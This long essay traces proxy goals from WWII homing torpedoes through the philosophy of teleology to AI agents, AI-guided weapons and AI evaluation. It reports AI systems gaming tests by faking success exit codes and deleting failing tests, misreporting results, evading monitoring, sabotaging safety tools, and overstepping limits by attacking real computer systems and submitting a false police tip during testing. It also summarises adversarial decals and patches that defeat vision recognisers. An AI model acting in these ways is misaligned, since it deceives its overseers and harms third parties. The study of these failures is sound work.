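A T5 on the WS setting might lose its target and circle in empty water until its battery ran down. The 1943 essay defines a goal by a relation to another object and requires signals from that object. The circling torpedo has neither an object nor a signal, yet it would be odd to say that it stopped being a target-seeking weapon when the ship left.

Taylor raised the problem of missing goals in 1950, and Israel Scheffler developed it in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). Scheffler also described the related difficulty of multiple goals. Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) explains this difficulty with Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole when nothing comes out. The cat may be waiting for a mouse, but its crouching fits other goals equally well.

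One answer is to identify a system's goal by what it would have done in other circumstances. On this view, a torpedo circling with no ship in range is seeking ships because it would have turned towards one that came within range. This is a sensible way to treat a machine, and engineers can check such claims on a test range. But Scheffler showed that the method produces too many goals, since a cat waiting for a mouse would also have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared. The T5 torpedo would likewise have turned towards a noisemaker or a fishing boat.

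The method can also miss a goal that a system does have. Tugby compares this with a problem about dispositions, which are properties such as being fragile or explosive. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent the reaction by absorbing the radiation, without changing the uranium itself. A decoy protects a ship in much the same way. It leaves the torpedo's mechanism intact, but "if a ship were there, the torpedo would hit it" is no longer true.

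The obvious repair, adding "unless something interferes", works only for somebody who already knows which goal the torpedo has. A noisemaker counts as interference if the torpedo seeks ships, but as the goal if it seeks noise.

Other philosophers have suggested that a system's goal is whatever it represents internally, so that a thermostat's goal is the temperature on its dial. The closest thing a T5 had to such a representation was the balance between its two channels. The circuit kept changing the torpedo's heading until neither side was much louder than the other, and nothing in the circuit represented a ship. This view at least gives the T5 a definite goal, but that goal is balanced sound, which was only a proxy for the ship its designers wanted it to hit.

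Tugby doubts that anyone will reduce goals to patterns of behaviour, and explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real property in its own right, a kind of power. Even if that idea is correct, an engineer with a captured T5 would still have to find out what its power was directed at.

### Had a decoyed torpedo made an error?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a general form of this puzzle, now known as the disjunction problem. A theory that says a thought means whatever causes it is clearly incomplete, because it leaves no room for error. For example, horses cause the thought "horse", but so does a cow on a dark night. Under this theory, the thought seems to mean "horse or cow on a dark night", so a person who mistakes the cow for a horse has made no error.

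A T5 turned towards escorts, merchant ships, noisemakers and sometimes other German torpedoes. If its target was whatever made it turn, then any of these counted as its target, and a T5 that turned towards a noisemaker had not been decoyed.

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to explain error by appealing to function, meaning what a part is supposed to do. In *Misrepresentation* (1986), Dretske discussed ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets point them along the earth's field, towards magnetic north and downwards, away from surface water, where the oxygen would harm them. A bar magnet nearby can send them up to the surface instead.

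Dretske's example is close to the torpedo's case because the direction of the magnetic field is a proxy for the direction of safe water. He was not sure the bacterium had made an error. Its magnet failed if its function was to show where safe water is, but worked perfectly if its function was only to align with the local magnetic field. He thought an organism has a better claim to represent a distant thing if it can detect that thing in several ways and learn new ones. By that standard, the Mark 24, which used depth as well as sound, had only a slightly better claim than the T5.

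Millikan gave a firmer answer in *Biosemantics* (1989). She looked at whatever uses the signal, in this case the bacterium's swimming. Swimming where its internal magnet points helps the bacterium only if safe water lies that way, so the internal magnet represents the direction of safe water, and the bar magnet makes it misrepresent that direction. In the T5, the rudder and eventually the warhead used the signal. Turning the rudder served the navy's purpose only when the sound came from an enemy ship, so a T5 that followed a decoy had failed.

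Fodor objected that natural selection cannot determine such precise functions. Frogs snap at flies, but also at other small, dark, moving things. Where nearly all such things are flies, selection favours the same frogs whether the function of snapping is to catch flies or to catch small, dark, moving things.

This objection is weaker for a torpedo, because its designers left records. The German navy wrote that the T5 was for use against escorts, but the answer still depends on whose records one uses. The naval staff wanted a weapon against escorts, the engineers designed hydrophones for a certain frequency, and some crews fired T5s at merchant ships. When one of those torpedoes hit a merchant ship, it did what its crew wanted but not what the naval staff had asked for.

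It is most reasonable to say that a decoyed torpedo followed its steering rule correctly but failed at its function. These judgements don't conflict, because they use different standards. A technician can fix a torpedo that doesn't follow its steering rule, but if the rule leads it to the wrong object, the designers have to change the rule.

### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener returned to the subject in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). By then he was more interested in whether machines had the right purposes than in whether they had purposes at all. He wrote that if we use a machine that acts too fast or too irrevocably for people to intervene once they have started it, we should first be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

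The T5 fits this description because its crew could not recall it after launch. Wiener was more concerned with machines that learn. He imagined one that plans a war after practising on war games. If the rules of the games counted the wrong things as victory, the machine might win under those rules while sacrificing everything the country wanted to protect.

Arthur Samuel, who had written a draughts program that learned from its own games, published a refutation the same year. He argued that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions come from its programmer, either directly or through rules the programmer specified.

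Samuel's argument works well for the T5, whose engineers designed it to compare two sound levels. It works less well for present-day learned systems. Their programmers specify how the system learns and what it gets rewarded for, but they do not write the rule it ends up following and may not know what that rule is.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) showed how a learned rule can differ from the intended one. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through levels that a program generates. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward. The agent received a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training.

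The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often went past the coin to the end of the level. Unlike a torpedo with a jammed rudder, it could still navigate well, but it was heading for the wrong place.

During training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" had led to the same behaviour and the same reward. This is Scheffler's problem of multiple goals in a form researchers can test. Nobody had chosen the end of the level as a proxy, and watching the agent succeed in training could not have revealed that it had become one.

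When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the failure became much rarer. The agent had learned the proxy only because following it always led to the coin in the original training levels. The test with a moved coin did not fully identify what the agent had learned, since "keep going right" and "reach the wall at the end" would both take it past the coin. Ruling one out would require another test, such as a level that ends on the left.

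The same paper describes an agent that learned to find a piece of cheese in the upper right-hand corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. These were small agents in simple games, so the results show that this failure can happen but are weak evidence of how often it happens in larger systems.

### Proxies in software agents

Automatic tests often determine whether software written by a language model counts as finished, so passing the tests is an obvious proxy for the model to follow. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) studied a model that learned to exploit such tests, a behavior known as reward hacking. One trick was to end the program early with the exit code that signals success, so that the tests appeared to have passed. The researchers had told the model about such tricks beforehand,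 so the experiment does not show how often a model would discover them unaided.

The model's behaviour also changed outside the coding tasks. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. A learned system's response to a proxy can affect what it does on other tasks because the same network produces all of its behaviour, whereas following a noisemaker did not change a torpedo's other behaviour.

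Similar behaviour occurs in ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2 per cent contained severe cases of misrepresenting success, and about 2 per cent severe cases of evading monitoring. In one less dramatic example, an agent assigned to convert a set of tests deleted one that kept failing, then reported that it had converted the tests.

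This agent mentioned in its written reasoning that it had removed the failing test, so it had the information to tell a tidy result from a finished job. The T5 never had the information to tell a ship from a noisemaker, though a better sensor might have helped. Both cases can fairly be called "following a proxy", but that description leaves out this difference.

Agents may also respond to what they think a test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong. A poor score can therefore mean that the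 agent guessed the wrong objective rather than that it knew the right one and ignored it.

### Did Claude think the real internet was a test?

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. At first Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September Anthropic published a longer investigation and partly withdrew this explanation.

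Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 describes the set-up, in which each model had to find a secret piece of information on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions falsely stated that there was no internet access and did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The assessment examines three incidents closely, and the models had a different view of their surroundings in each.

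**Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. In its reasoning, it recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise because the name matched and the network could reach it. This is the closest of the three to a torpedo's false target, since a real object happened to meet the model's criteria. But the model could also respond to other evidence, and it went ahead much less often when Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

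An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that the internet it saw was a complete copy. It later identified the mistake and stopped attacking at once. In most reruns it carried on attacking, although the original run looks like an honest error followed by a correction.

Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest case. It put a harmful package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 systems installed it. The model then got into a security company's database using credentials leaked by one of those systems. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

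Anthropic tested that statement by editing the evidence in the record and running the model again from the same point. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

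These reruns test what a system would have done in other circumstances, which is the philosophers' question. They provide much better evidence than the model's own account, and Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". One of its automatic monitoring methods had the same weakness. It relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, so it would have missed the incident.

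But the reruns do not fully settle what the model believed. Someone who thinks a simulation is likely and someone who does not care either way may both ignore moderate evidence that their surroundings are real. Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the situation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result cannot show what they would do on the real internet.

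In October the company reported a separate group of less serious cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of Claude's web tool

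Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

These categories describe what Claude did but don't show whether it took the websites for test pages. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields empty. The tip was false, whatever the model took the page to be. As with Scheffler's cat, two explanations fit the behaviour. The model may have thought the form was a practice page, or it may simply have been completing a form.

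### Reading a proxy and inferring one

The torpedo differs from these systems mainly in how people can find out what signal it follows. German engineers chose the T5's proxy, and anyone with the circuit diagram could identify it. The diagram showed every input to the rudder, so a reader could also see what was missing, such as the ship's nationality.

The Allies had the circuit to study, but they still failed to foresee the torpedo's wide swing behind a decoy. Afterwards they could trace the swing to the circuit, and the explanation applied to every torpedo with the same electronics.

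A learned system has no such diagram. Its network contains all the numbers that produce its behaviour, but nobody chose those numbers to stand for "coin", "end of the level" or "authorised target". Researchers have to infer which proxy the system follows by changing the situation, questioning the model or looking for patterns in its internal activity.

Anthropic used all three methods on Mythos 5. The company had the whole model and could rerun it from any point in the incident, whereas the Allies spent most of a year working from prisoners' descriptions of the T5. Even so, analysis of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, and a search of the training data did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

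## Do AI-guided weapons misidentify targets for the same reasons?

Like homing torpedoes, AI-guided weapons can misidentify targets because they act on a proxy for the target, and the wrong object can match that proxy. But some errors may start with a mistaken record of the target rather than with what the weapon senses.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The Patriot was highly automated, like present-day AI-guided weapons, but it followed rules that people had written, as the T5 torpedo did. Investigators could therefore work out which rule had failed.

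Early on 23 March, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members on board. The Patriot's radar display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions, coming straight at the battery, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and a few other characteristics. Its criteria were "very broad" because they had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

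One of the characteristics was the lack of a reply from the Tornado's IFF (identification friend or foe), a system that military aircraft carry to answer radio signals from friendly forces. An encrypted reply would have prevented the mistake, but the IFF had a fault, probably a power failure of a kind that the cockpit did not display. The pilots had procedures for flying without IFF, but could use them only if they knew it had failed. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, which the Patriot battery had not loaded. The inquiry thought this might be because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

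A reply was good evidence that an aircraft was friendly, but silence was much weaker evidence that it was hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter would also be silent.

A person made the final decision to fire. The inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, and believed that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if they had waited. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, says they had less than 10 seconds. The inquiry's figure is more credible because it had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions the time only in passing. In either case, the crew had little to check the display against, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

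That trust was misplaced. According to Hawley, earlier tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified targets. Its developers assumed that operators would catch these errors, but nobody tested whether they could, and many users still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. In the second shootdown, the Patriot misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

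American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, so two friendly aircraft amount to 18 per cent. This makes the system look hopeless at telling aircraft from missiles, but the percentage depends heavily on what was in the sky. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted 41,000 coalition flights during the 30-day campaign and only nine enemy missiles that Patriot had to engage. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500. To keep friendly aircraft down to 5 per cent of its engagements, the Patriot could have afforded only one mistake in about 87,000 flights. (Many flights never came near a Patriot, so its true error rate per aircraft tracked was higher.)

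The Board found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. Allied aircrews had avoided the same problem with the Mark 24 by not dropping it near their own ships.

### The missiles that hit Atlantic Conveyor

Friendly aircraft met the Patriot's criteria by accident. A defender can also supply a decoy on purpose, and the weapon may then find another target, as happened in the Falklands War. On 25 May 1982, two Argentine aircraft fired Exocet missiles at a British carrier group. An Exocet flies to where its target should be, then switches on a radar and homes on a large echo. The British fired chaff, clouds of reflective strips that give a false echo. Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament, reports that a minister later said the missiles had failed to find a warship and had locked on to the container ship Atlantic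 Conveyor, at the edge of their search area. Twelve people aboard the ship died.

The fullest account of the attack is *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* (Brooks, 2022). Brooks, who had served aboard Atlantic Conveyor as an officer, reconstructed the attack from the inquiry report, ships' logs and witnesses. The pilots had probably aimed at the carrier HMS Hermes. The frigate HMS Ambuscade lay in between and fired chaff, and the missiles flew through it and came out with no target. Ahead were Hermes, bow-on and trailing its own chaff, and Atlantic Conveyor, which had no chaff because there had been no time to fit the launchers.

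A noisemaker could hold a T5 until its battery ran down, because the torpedo kept turning back to the noise. The Exocets were flying at about 10 miles a minute and had nothing solid to hit in the chaff, so they passed through it. The chaff protected the carriers as intended, but it broke the missiles' lock on one ship and left the missiles armed and searching, so the outcome depended on which other ships were in front of them.

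Brooks also found that Hermes had ordered Atlantic Conveyor to turn to a heading of 040 degrees, which would have put her side to the missiles. The plan had been to turn her stern to them, on a heading of 130 degrees, to give a smaller echo. Brooks suspects the signal was garbled, because an order to turn 40 degrees to port would have produced the right heading. The inquiry report documents the order, but the explanation is a guess. The effect of the turn is also uncertain, because lookouts first saw the missiles only about 30 degrees off the ship's stern, so she may not have been showing much of her side when they locked on to her.

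### How a learned recogniser names a target

The Patriot and the Exocet used rules that an engineer could write down, whereas a learned image recogniser gets its rule from examples. Its input is a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. A neural network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes them through more layers that do the same. The output is a score for each class it was trained to recognise, such as "fishing boat" or "truck". A detector, the type most useful for a weapon, also draws a box round each object and reports the object if its score is above a threshold.

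During training, a program shows the network labelled pictures and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch so that the correct class scores higher next time. The network learns whatever distinguishes the classes in those pictures. That may be the shape of a hull, but it may also be the colour of the water or the usual camera angle. If something that was constant in training changes, the score can change too, much as the game-playing agent ran past the coin when researchers moved it.

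Even tiny changes can matter, because a score adds up so many small contributions. Take a simplified recogniser that has one layer and only two classes, "tank" and "not a tank". It looks at a picture of 40,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and gives each pixel a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. If the total score is s, the recogniser's confidence that it sees a tank is

1 / (1 + e^(−s))

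With a score of 2, the recogniser is 88 per cent confident. If someone changes every pixel by 0.01, too little for a person to notice, and always in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 40,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 4. It is then −2, and the confidence is 12 per cent. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only 0.02, so the recogniser would cope well with ordinary noise and tests with noisy pictures would not reveal the weakness. Real networks have many layers, so this explains only part of their behaviour.

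People call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. An enemy in the field can't adjust each pixel in a weapon's camera image, but can put a strong pattern on part of an object. In 2018, researchers showed that stickers could make an image-recognition system classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

### Hiding vehicles with printed patterns

A pattern that works on a computer may fail on a real vehicle. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed roof decals to defeat recognition from a drone overhead. Designers of such patterns usually allow colours that their printer may not be able to reproduce. This team printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and used only colours their printer could reproduce. They also made the decal fit on one flat panel and removed detail too fine for the camera.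 In their example, each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, so a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide.

The decal worked much better at low altitude. In simulated pictures from almost directly overhead, it defeated one recogniser in 69 per cent of cases at 19 to 30 metres, but in under 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. The designers had full access to that recogniser, which an enemy might not have. The decals were much less effective against detectors, hiding between 3 and 7 per cent of vehicles, while decals of the same size without the special pattern hid between 1 and 5 per cent.

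It was also hard to make one pattern work everywhere. Printable decals each designed for a single picture succeeded in all 24 pictures tested, but one printable design meant for every vehicle succeeded in only 42 per cent of them. A real attacker would need the general design, because nobody knows in advance what picture a drone will take.

The team also ran a physical test, photographing two model vehicles with and without the decal. The decal never worked in the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated altitudes. This is weak evidence that such decals are harmless, because a decal that worked 13 per cent of the time would still fail all 21 times in about one test in 20. The test also used a detector, the kind of recogniser that the decals had barely affected in simulation.

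*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports a much higher success rate. Its researchers put camouflage film on a 1:18 scale model car and photographed it from various angles and distances. The camouflage defeated three groups of recognisers in 66, 73 and 71 per cent of tests. Camouflage on the bodywork can cover more of a car than a roof decal and is visible from the side, which probably explains some of the difference. Both teams used scale models, so neither result measures how often a pattern would protect a full-size vehicle outdoors.

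A decoy can also work simply by resembling the target. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes ways to mislead camera drones that follow a person, including an umbrella printed with a photograph of the person carrying it. The drone may lock on to the printed figure and fly closer, because the figure is smaller than the real person and so seems farther away. This method requires no knowledge of machine learning. It is also the closest to what a noisemaker did to a T5, since it presents the system with a convincing imitation of its target.

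### Boats that look harmless

Most of this research measures whether a pattern can hide a real target. The people aboard the Tornado and Atlantic Conveyor died from the opposite error, in which a weapon treated the wrong object as a target. A recogniser can be easily made to miss real targets without being likely to make that error, so results about hiding don't by themselves show how likely misidentification is.

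Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, distinguished between hiding a boat from a recogniser and making the recogniser mislabel it. The study concerns shore cameras that watch for uncrewed boats carrying explosives. In entirely digital tests, printable patches added to the hulls in pictures of hostile boats hid 18 to 29 per cent of the boats when the designer knew the recogniser or a closely related one, and 5 to 8 per cent when the recogniser was of a different kind. But in 420 attempts, no patch made the camera label a hostile boat as a harmless one. The difference matters because radar still detects a boat that the camera misses, so a defender can sound an alarm whenever the radar finds something the camera does not.

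A disguised boat would not set off that alarm, because the camera does detect a boat and classifies it as harmless. Houthi forces in Yemen have attacked shipping with converted fishing boats, and boats in such attacks have carried dummies to make them look crewed. Reifschneider assumed that this kind of disguise fools the camera and did not test it. The assumption is reasonable, because a converted fishing boat still looks like a fishing boat. The recogniser also had few examples of hostile craft, which made up only 300 of the 71,501 labelled vessels in its image collection.

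The proposed safeguard compares the camera's label with the boat's movement. If the camera sees a pleasure boat, the system checks whether it is moving as pleasure boats normally do near that port. One check uses speed, with a limit of 21.9 knots. The other uses closing rate, the speed at which the boat gets nearer to the place under protection, with a limit of 10.9 knots. For a boat travelling at speed v and heading at an angle θ away from its target, the closing rate is

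v × cos θ

A boat heading straight in at 20 knots closes at 20 knots, but one steering 60 degrees off closes at only 10. Reifschneider joined simulated attacks to recorded tracks of real boats and got these results for attacks that began within four nautical miles.

| Attack by a boat that looks like a pleasure boat | Caught by speed check | Caught by closing-rate check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 knots, straight in | 12% | 95% |
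| 20 knots, 60 degrees off | 11% | 27% |
| 20 knots, 60 degrees off, then turning in at 1 mile | 12% | 93% |
| 30 knots, 70 degrees off | 99% | 27% |

The low figures overstate what the checks achieved, because most of those alarms came from the recorded, innocent part of the track. An attacker who knows both limits can therefore stay under them, but the approach from six miles out then takes at least 31 minutes, which gives the defenders more time to look. If the boat turns in at the last mile, the closing-rate check usually catches it, but typically with only half a minute's warning.

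The motion check is harder to deceive than the Mark 24's depth limit was, because an attacker has to change how the boat moves, and radar measures that movement independently of the camera. The two checks together still flagged 4.9 per cent of innocent approaches, and 12.3 per cent of those by pleasure boats. That false alarm rate may be acceptable if an alarm sends out a patrol boat. If an alarm fired a weapon, about one innocent pleasure boat in eight would be in danger, and in a busy port nearly all the boats that set off the alarm would be innocent.

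Disguise also endangers the people being imitated. Once some fishing boats carry explosives, defenders have reason to distrust all fishing boats, even though the fishermen have done nothing to cause that distrust.

### The school at Minab

A weapon can also hit the wrong thing because its user chose the wrong target. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according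 to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

If the reports about old intelligence are right, a person or program relied on a record that described the site wrongly, and the weapon then went where it was sent. This would differ from the T5's errors because it involved no decoy and did not require a seeker to mistake a school for a military building. It would be closer to aiming a straight-running torpedo at a friendly ship. A better seeker would not have helped, and might have made the hit more certain.

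Such errors are possible because most of the work of choosing targets comes before the choice of weapon. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) uses military doctrine and conversations with more than fifty practitioners to describe NATO's six-phase targeting process. Staff analyse, check and rank possible targets in the second phase, and match weapons to them only in the third. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of the work. The figure is rough and predates Maven's use in Iran, but it supports Ekelhof's argument that the debate should cover autonomous targeting as well as autonomous weapons. Requiring a person to approve every strike gives limited protection if that person sees the same outdated record as the software, particularly at a rate of one strike every 86 seconds.

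Over-reliance on AI, the other cause in the press reports, would make the case more like the Patriot's. The Patriot's crew could also have refused to fire, but they had only the computer's conclusion to rely on. Without the official findings, nobody outside the investigation can say how much each cause contributed.

### The argument over limits

Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons need new law. Robert Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, thinks the existing rules are mostly adequate. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, he treats autonomous functions as ordinary practice going back eight decades to the Mark 24, and he calls that record effective, reliable and safe. The Patriot's record in 2003 is hard to reconcile with his claim of safety.

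American policy distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has chosen. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human involvement. The Mark 24 was semi-autonomous according to Work, because an aircrew chose the submarine. But after its release the torpedo had no record of which submarine the crew had chosen and would follow any suitable noise, as Harvard's engineers found when their torpedo went after a fishing boat. The semi-autonomous label therefore describes the crew's intention better than the weapon's capabilities.

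The United States has been cautious about weapons that search for their own targets. According to Work, their designers restricted the classes of target they could attack and the area and duration of their searches. The CAPTOR mine of 1979 was anchored in deep water, where it listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo at a hostile one. It ignored surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. The LOCAAS, a small flying weapon, could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never put it into service because officials feared it would attack the wrong things, especially over larger areas or longer flights.

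Area and duration matter because a target can quickly move far from its last known position. A ship that can make 30 knots may be anywhere within five nautical miles of that position after 10 minutes, and anywhere within 10 miles after 20. Doubling the time quadruples the area the ship could be in, and with it the number of other ships the weapon is likely to encounter.

*Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, an article in Nature, and the International Committee of the Red Cross both call for new rules that would set the same three limits, on the type of target, the area and the duration of use. The Red Cross also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. On the three shared limits, Work and these critics disagree less about what makes a weapon risky than about who should set the limits. Work would leave them to commanders and military policy, while the critics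 want binding rules. The Pentagon cancelled LOCAAS, a risky weapon, without a treaty, which is some evidence for Work's view. But another government, or the same one in a harder war, might decide differently.

The two sides also disagree about human supervision. Work objects to requiring that a person be able to stop a weapon at every stage, and gives the example of a bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators. This is a good argument against supervising each munition, but it doesn't apply to a weapon that searches for half an hour.

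According to Work, people also make many of these mistakes. An analysis of the war in Afghanistan attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces to misidentification, mostly by people. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Work blames overloaded commanders and suggests that better automation might have prevented the shootdown. Hawley cites the same incident as an early warning about how people interact with automated systems. Both may be right, since a computer can reduce a crew's workload and also leave them less able to notice its errors.

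The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review new kinds of autonomous weapon. Work points out that it does not require a person to approve or watch every attack.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. In 2019 they agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force, but they had not agreed on how to define the weapons. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a few opponents can block a binding rule. In May 2025 the General Assembly held separate consultations in New York, which included countries that have not joined the convention.

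The Patriot's history after 2003 shows that requiring human judgment may not be enough to prevent misidentification. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, and the Army tried new software and a new command post meant to give them more complete information. Hawley's team followed the trial in 2005 and 2006. The soldiers completed their training events without reaching the required standard, and during the test they still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often.

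## Are AI systems tested any better before they are used?

AI systems go through far more test runs than torpedoes did, but their tests have some of the same faults. A developer may evaluate a model using another model that has the same weaknesses, mark correct work as wrong, or test under conditions unlike those of real use. A model can also sometimes recognise a test, which was not a problem in torpedo testing.

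### Models that judge models

The Mark 14's depth recorder agreed with its depth gear because the flow of water caused errors in both. A similar problem can arise when a language model grades the work of other models. Developers often give a model a question and one or more answers and ask it for a score or a ranking, because human judges are slower and cost more.

Some biases of these judges are fairly easy to find. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that judges favour answers because of their position in a list, length or emotional tone. A tester can correct for position by presenting the same answers in both orders. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, has no equally simple fix.

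*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI ordinarily do. The models rated their own output above better human work. Epoch could detect this because people had graded the work by hand. If Epoch had relied on the models' ratings instead, the models might have appeared to beat the staff.

An AI model judging a set of answers may prefer its own because it is the best one, not because the model is biased. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, therefore compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the ranking that a panel of other models gave it. Every judge placed its own answer higher than the panel did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1 per cent of judgments. The judges did not know which model had written which answer, and telling them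 slightly reduced the effect, so they seem to respond to something in the text rather than to the author's name.

The comparison can only show how one judge differs from the others. If every model on the panel made the same medical error, they would all rank a wrong answer highly, and the measured bias would be zero.

Related models may be especially likely to share errors. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested AI judges that work with both images and text, and all of them favoured their own output. In nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models, the judge also favoured the related model's output. Coin tosses would produce nine or more out of 12 about 7 per cent of the time, so the evidence that judges favour related models is only suggestive.

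Self-preference could already affect people outside AI testing. Many employers use language models to screen job applications, and many applicants use them to write their résumés. The University of Maryland (2026) describes an experiment with more than 2,200 résumés in which models favoured résumés they had written over human-written ones of equal quality. The rate of self-preference ranged from about 67 to 82 per cent.

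As with the depth recorder, more runs do not remove the bias. Testers need a human grader or an answer that a program can check.

### Correct work marked wrong

Automatic checks can be wrong too. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified compares models on a fixed set of 500 real problems from public software projects. A model has to repair a program without seeing the tests that will decide whether the repair works. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark appeared in 2024.

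In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

| Flaw | Share of audited problems | Approximate number |
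|---|---|---|
| Test demands details the task did not require | 35.5% | 49 |
| Test checks for functions the task did not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

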